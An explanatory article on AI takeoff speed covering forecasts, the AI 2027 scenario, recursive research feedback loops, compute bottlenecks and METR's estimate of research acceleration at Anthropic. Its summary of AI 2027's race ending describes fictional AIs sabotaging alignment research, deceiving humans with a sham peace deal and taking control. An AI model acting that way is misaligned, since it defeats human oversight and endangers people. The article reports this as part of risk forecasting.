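# AI takeoff speed: what limits it, what those limits mean for catastrophic risk, and how views of it shape policy

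## What takeoff speed means

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. Writers usually measure takeoff from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Many measure it to the arrival of superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The interval matters to AI safety because it is the time people would have to notice a problem and act.

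Takeoff speed differs from a timeline, which is how long it will take AI to reach a named level of capability. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that a decade ago the argument about AI risk was largely about timelines, with AGI perhaps twenty years away or perhaps more than a century. Today even people who doubt that AI threatens human survival often expect AGI within five or ten years, though they still disagree with those who worry about that threat on nearly everything else.

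Suppose an engineer and an economist have the same timeline, with both expecting AGI in the middle of 2028, but disagree about what happens next. The engineer thinks AGI will take over the research that improves AI, that superintelligence will follow within months, and that by 2030 there will be machines that human science would have needed centuries to build. The engineer therefore expects the world of 2032 to have very little in common with the present. The economist thinks AGI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the world of 2032 about 2% richer than it would otherwise have been.

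In real disputes, people's beliefs about takeoff usually affect the dates they forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted in November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an explosive speed-up that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil traced the gap mainly to one question about takeoff, which is whether AI can multiply the pace of AI research without more chips or much new data from the outside world. Erdil doubts it can, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Cotra makes the general point in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science.

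Loose definitions of AGI add to the confusion. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI in a year or two are more likely than others to mean a mild version of it. A mild AGI is further from superintelligence, so the takeoff they forecast looks longer than it would if they measured it from a stricter milestone.

### Ways to measure it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has changed since then. Bostrom's moderate category includes both a ten-month takeoff, which most people in the field would now call fast, and a five-year takeoff, which many would now call slow.

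This measure is weak because both ends of the interval are vague. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a more precise end point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a superintelligence must lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median human. This helps if there is a scale of ability on which to compare the two gaps.

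Subtracting one median forecast date from another does not give a takeoff speed. Lifland's median dates for AI that automates coding and for AI that beats top experts at every intellectual task were three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between the two was about a year and a quarter. The difference arises because both the wait for automated coding and the interval after it have a long tail of slow outcomes. When two such quantities are added, the median of the sum usually exceeds the sum of the medians.

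In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, proposed a test based on the economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year; at 2% a year, roughly the recent pace of the richest economies, doubling takes 35 years. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be an upheaval by ordinary standards. The underlying dispute was about how much AI would change the world before AGI. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world already by the time AGI arrived. Those who expected a fast takeoff thought something would keep those weaker systems far less useful, so AGI would arrive in a world that still looked fairly normal.

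Past growth mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts searched for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are rough, so these are weak precedents for a sudden jump.

Economic output can also be a misleading guide to when takeoff happens and how fast it is. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against relying on GDP for either purpose, at least without caveats, and *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives one reason. If the AI-driven part of the economy starts tiny and grows at an accelerating rate, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test, even though AI had advanced gradually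 throughout.

The opposite error is also possible. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel (2026), in the episode *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If that happened but factories and power stations took several years to catch up, economic output might well double over four years before it doubled in one. The takeoff would then count as slow, even though superintelligence had been built within a year.

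Tom Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also defined takeoff by capability but started it earlier. Davidson's takeoff runs from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. This definition avoids the contested terms and includes the period before AGI that Christiano's dispute was about.

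Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Over the past twenty years or so, scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes at some average rate in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. One calendar year at that rate counts as a year of progress. If AI became able to do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, takeoff speed would be the number of years of progress made in each calendar year after that. A speed of one would mean the pace had not changed. At a speed of fifty, people in 2029 would have the technology that humans alone would have reached around 2078.

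Cotra draws three curves from that same starting point, as illustrations of what people believe and not as fits to data:

- **Fast takeoff.** Physical technology hardly moves at first, because the action is in software: AI improves AI, and within months the result is unfathomably superhuman. Then, in months, weeks or even days, that AI creates technologies that would have taken humans centuries, among them molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.
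- **Slow takeoff.** AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop gets going only once machines also do the physical work on which AI depends. The curve starts to rise before the fully automated scientist exists, and it climbs less steeply.
- **Hardly any takeoff.** Automated research makes science and engineering modestly faster, or merely keeps them at their old pace when they would otherwise have stagnated. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of existential risk from AI hold this view, and thinks that the choice of curve lies behind much of the quarrel over policy.

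The middle curve's name is easy to misread, because on the slow view the world still goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within years. A child who started school in the year of AGI could expect to finish school in that world. Someone who argues for slow takeoff in Cotra's sense is much closer to the fast camp than to the economist of 2028, and an argument against the fast curve doesn't by itself support the flat one.

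### *AI 2027*, an extreme near-term scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known account of a takeoff near the fast end. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, with its rivals three to nine months behind.

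| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 raises the factor to 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders; the factor reaches 4 |
| Mid-2027 | OpenBrain has automated most of its research; the factor reaches 10 |
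| End of 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots in an "industrial explosion" |
| 2030 | In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone |

The factor in the table is called a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time in research, including running experiments. It excludes gains from more computing power, which account for about half of current AI progress.

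For much of the story, the multiplier lags far behind the increase in labour. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which *AI 2027* equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because research requires more than coding. OpenBrain then trains its models in research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth trying. By the middle of the year the multiplier reaches ten, and the company goes on to build Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. From then on, each generation speeds up work on the next. In the scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

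Meanwhile the AIs develop goals of their own. Staff find signs that the models are sabotaging research into keeping AI under human direction, and someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. With China only months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story then branches depending on how they vote.

In the race ending, which the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps developing its AIs. The AIs shape their successors to serve their own goals and spread through the company and the government. In 2028 they strike a deal with China's AIs that humans mistake for a peace settlement, and by 2030 they control everything that matters. They then kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes this last step in an essay, and Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response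 to AI 2027*.

In the slowdown ending, the company pauses for a few months, moves to a safer design and ends up with AIs that follow instructions, although it cannot be sure of that at the time. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on a few months being enough, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. Even the good ending may leave power with very few people.

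A later note to *AI 2027* says that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and it then slipped to about 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

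Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large shift came on 10 November, after the evaluation group METR estimated how much faster research was going inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think 2027 will likely bring an AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction but puts the chance of the automated researcher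 arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These updates mainly shifted the timeline back and forth. In February 2026, when the forecast dates were at their latest, Kokotajlo's median takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence was still about a year, as in the scenario. Lifland's was about two years, though Lifland gave roughly a one in five chance that it would take ten years or more.

### Three different paces

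In *AI 2027*, research, industry and adoption move at different speeds. OpenBrain does years' worth of research in 2027, while factories and robots change little until 2028. The US Department of Defense is already buying OpenBrain's services in late 2026, but its procurement rules delay their use.

Progress inside an AI company needs ideas, code and computing power to test them. It does not need customers, and outsiders may not see it, as when OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in AI 2027. Progress in physical technology needs laboratories, materials and machines as well as thought. Adoption depends on other people, who have to buy the systems, rebuild their work around them and sometimes get permission. Bostrom and Davidson measure the pace of progress inside AI companies, while Cotra measures the pace of physical technology. Christiano's test covers all three, since economic output rises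 only when someone uses a capability.

Slow adoption does not necessarily mean a gradual takeoff. If every new capability took five years to reach the economy, economic impact would follow the same curve as capability, five years later. But more capable AI may be easier to adopt, because it can do more of the work of integrating itself into a business. The delay would then shrink as capability grew, and several years of accumulated advances could reach the economy almost at once.

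Mowshowitz distinguishes six events that people may have in mind when they ask how much time is left. They include AI reaching a given capability, AI having a given effect on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, these events happen years apart. Superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, the physical build-up starts in 2028, and most people are alive until 2030, long after they could have changed the outcome.

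## The feedback loop in AI research and what slows it

Research inside AI companies can speed up before factories and customers do, because the AI it produces can also do research. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is software-driven if it comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on the software-driven version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

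### From one model to the next

The loop starts when a company puts a new model to work on its own AI research. The model writes code, finds bugs, proposes experiments and reads the results, and the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. This extra research labour produces software improvements, such as a training method that needs less computing power or a more efficient way to run a finished model. The company builds those improvements into its next model. The next round then starts with more research labour than the last, because each copy gets more done, the same chips can run more copies, or both.

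AI could supply a very large amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that the first such models will need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the models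 became more efficient.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The same has happened in agriculture and drug development. People find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. AI research will speed up only if the labour that AI supplies grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

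### The condition for acceleration

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The break-even point is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took.

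The general version uses a quantity called the returns to research effort, written r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Let A stand for software efficiency and R for all the research effort so far, both set to 1 at the start, so that A = R^r. Then:

1. To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). The new effort that each doubling requires therefore also grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next.
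2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort it supplies each month is proportional to A. That effort doubles every time A doubles.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows doubling times for three values of r, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

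| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 135% | 100% | 79% |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fourth doubling | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

With r at 1.5, the pace after ten doublings is ten times what it was at the start. If the formula held forever, infinitely many more doublings would happen in the next three months, and efficiency would become infinite. That can't happen, because chips run only so fast and some problems have to be solved in order, so extra researchers can't always save time. There must also be a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips, and r has to fall towards zero as researchers approach it. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability. If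 it lies far above, there is room for enormous progress before the acceleration ends.

Even if r is below 1, software could still improve dramatically within a year. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, but a sudden influx of millions of automated researchers might cut that to a month or two. Forethought calculates that if it took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown became obvious. That is roughly as much as AI now gains in a year from software, hardware and extra spending combined, and it would come from systems that could already do AI research.

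### What past progress implies for r

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort in each of three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval is 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

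Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every four and a half months. They find that, starting from this pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That result depends on more than r. The version of the formula behind it has separate terms for how much adding researchers speeds up progress and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the averaged estimates, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call figures like this unrealistic, since researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. They hope that r, the ratio of the two terms, is more reliable than either term alone. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same,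 the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still fast, but the difference shows that the 17-month figure is only a rough estimate.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Counts of language papers, for example, miss the computer vision research whose ideas were used in language models. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly threefold. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. But this measure leaves out academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

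A deeper problem is that computing power was growing rapidly during all this software progress, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have depended on bigger machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and much less in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, and these would raise r. Forethought estimated r at about 1 to 4 from past data and lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware.

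### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Estimates of r usually describe a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their test is whether AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in human staff or computing power.

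One model represents AI research as a diagram in which arrows connect inputs to outputs. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Existing software affects the rate of new discoveries through two loops. One is direct, usually because existing software makes new discoveries harder to find. The other is indirect, because better software makes AI more capable and therefore more useful in research. Progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

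To put numbers on this condition, they rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their estimate for this factor is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
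- **The effect of capability on research.** There is almost no direct evidence on how much each extra point raises research effort, so they solve for the value it would need. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% a point.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic staff surveyed for the report on another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overstate such gains. Speeding up an engineer's tasks also speeds up research by less, because research needs computing power too.

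This finding and an r above 1 can both be correct. The r calculation assumes AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency today raises research effort by only about 48%. That figure should rise towards 100% as AI takes over more of the work. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point is growing. METR's more recent measurements inside Anthropic are relevant to the same quantity.

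The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Replacing the tripling with that figure, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Other evidence suggests the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, and if efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1. The calculation doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way, but it can't firmly rule one out either.

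### Experiment compute

Researchers usually have to test an idea about training before they know whether it works. Experiment compute is the computing power they use for these tests, as distinct from training or running the final model. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. If the number of automated researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same, they could have to wait to run their experiments.

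How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra labour without extra compute is useless. Above one, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew tenfold, or without limit, while compute stayed fixed.

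| Elasticity of substitution | Tenfold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) | 3.5 times | no limit |
| 0.83, equal shares | 2.8 times | about 30 times |
| 0.5, equal shares | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

The rows of the table are fairly close together for a tenfold increase in labour but differ enormously when labour is unlimited. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the figure of 30 as the maximum speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers at that elasticity. Compute would then be a bottleneck, since nothing could push research past that speed. Yet at thirty times the usual pace, two and a half years of progress would fit into a month. An elasticity only slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not an intelligence explosion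 in the ordinary sense of the term.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 makes the condition on r much harder to meet. With compute fixed, only labour grows, so labour's share of the work scales down the returns. If that share is 0.55, as in the first row, r must exceed 1.8 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill think labour's share at OpenAI is only about a third. They point out that this cuts all their estimates by a factor of three, which would put them between about 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their 17-month calculation and treat it as a separate source of friction. The calculation therefore assumes that extra labour needs no extra compute, which the researchers whose data it uses doubt.

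Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They gathered estimates of staff numbers, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more heavily companies shifted towards compute in response, the easier it probably is to substitute compute for researchers.

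Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the simpler one, the input is raw computing power. As its price fell, companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make computing power easy to replace with labour. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to a researcher's wage. Companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10, in effect zero.

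The opposite answers come from different assumptions about how large an experiment must be. If researchers can learn what they need from tests of a fixed size, they can run more of them each year as computing power gets cheaper. But if a test is informative only when it is nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve, tests get more expensive as the models grow. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they make the tests and the final training run cheaper in the same proportion.

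The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of training compute. The later estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs gives a very different ratio. A ratio that changed over time would particularly distort the version based on large experiments, because that version in effect assumes that companies could always run the same number of them. The simpler version is sensitive to how computing costs are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

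The most common reply to the bottleneck argument is that automated researchers could rely on small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties before training it, using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought suggests that automated researchers could make such predictions more generally. They could also design each experiment more carefully, stop it once the result was clear, and concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as writing better instructions and tools for existing models.

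Learning from smaller experiments would speed up AI research, but a one-time improvement wouldn't keep it accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. If that ratio then stays fixed, the number of tests stops growing, and the bottleneck returns as labour multiplies. To prevent this, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. This is hardest for algorithms that help only in larger training runs. They can look useless in a small test, and they remain useless until someone has the chips for a larger run.

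### The length of training runs

A new generation of AI also takes time to train. Training runs for the most advanced models can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten that wait. A company can avoid the wait by improving a model it already has, or shorten it by using gains in efficiency to finish training sooner. In an example from Forethought, algorithms become thirty times as efficient. The company uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to build a more powerful model.

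Companies now choose long training runs partly because they lose little by waiting. If a model would be out of date within weeks, they would have a strong reason to train it faster. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software-driven explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how far these workarounds can go, and say there is no direct evidence on how tight the constraint would be.

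In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if the time between generations can't fall below some minimum. Growth eventually stops accelerating and becomes exponential, until a limit on capability ends it. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. In the example above with r at 1.5, the fourth doubling already takes three months, so progress would never go faster than twice its starting pace. With a minimum of one month, efficiency could still grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The minimum would restrict growth less if a single generation could bring several doublings.

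### Research tasks that AI cannot do

AI will do most of AI research before it can do all of it, and the tasks it can't yet do may slow the rest. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem for the economy as a whole. When machines make some tasks nearly free, the tasks that still need people account for most of the time and cost. If every task is necessary, further progress in the automated ones soon makes little difference.

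For example, suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and at no cost. All the human researchers can then work on the remaining 10%, with ten times as many people on each task as before. If no task can make up for another, research goes ten times as fast, and adding more AI cannot speed it up further. The limit is higher if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. It is 100 times the original pace when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and about 370 times when it is 0.61.

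These limits are fixed only while the share of tasks left to humans is fixed. If AI learned to do 99% of the tasks instead of 90%, the lowest of these limits would rise from ten times the original pace to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that research can keep accelerating without ever being fully automated if the human share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues write that, in an economic model covering both software and hardware, sufficiently fast automation could in principle also overcome such bottlenecks.

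Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that r usually combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Large numbers can't always replace skill. For example, no crowd of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But if AI learns more tasks while the number of chips and the efficiency stay the same, the same computing power has to cover more work. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement, and the slower one limits its speed.

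To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Using the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Each kind of improvement then gets its own version of r, which has to exceed 1:

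| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurs when the inputs vary across the range of published estimates, and Tadepalli warns against treating it as a forecast. The simulations also leave out limits on experiment compute and training compute, which would make an explosion less likely. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. How fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. This rate also moves the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues from 15% to 7%, so measuring it better would greatly narrow the dispute.

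The favourable result for capability rests on a strong assumption in Tadepalli's model, that a task's difficulty is determined by how long it takes a person. Under that assumption, the human share of the work shrinks steadily as AI's time horizon grows. But some short decisions, such as which of ten promising ideas should get the company's computing power, may be hard for other reasons. If AI stayed poor at even a few essential tasks of that kind, the bottleneck would remain despite rapid progress on longer ones. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will be automated last.

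### Data and the limits of narrow improvement

Language models gained much of their knowledge from internet text. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 there will probably not be enough new text to keep AI improving even at today's pace, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and coding, companies have found a partial substitute. The model makes many attempts, a program checks which succeed, and the model learns from the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can change a training program and test whether the result improves. It suits biology less well, because checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment. Some kinds of data can be collected only by using AI in the world.

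Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train open language models, is sceptical that this will be enough. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, Lambert argues that most advances in algorithms come from work on data, which is messy. For the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found by accident that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. An automated optimiser would not have found this by following a score. Lambert expects AI to be good at raising a clear score by trial and error, but much worse at the intuition that leads someone to attempt a model like GPT-3.

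One reader commented on the article that *AI 2027* already takes this into account. The scenario's largest speed-ups come only after AI beats the best people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts. The disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to get from excellent coding to excellent research. Some later evidence counts against Lambert. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But choosing well among ideas people have proposed is easier than coming up with one that starts a new line of research.

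If AI remains much better at some parts of research than others, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use equal amounts of computing power, reducing that one's use to zero halves the total, and after that there is nothing more to gain from it. Other improvements have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast.

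They also think an acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad in the near term. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms and at other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software, while improving more slowly in messier fields and at most of what the economy pays for. The gap could close if a narrow system discovered a general improvement, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples while they are in use.

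## How fast AI research is accelerating in 2026

An acceleration that begins in narrow technical work would appear first inside the companies that build the models, where outsiders can rarely look. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

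### METR's estimate

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

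The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only the error in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, which affects how many points a model gains by solving the hardest tasks. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

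Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

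METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

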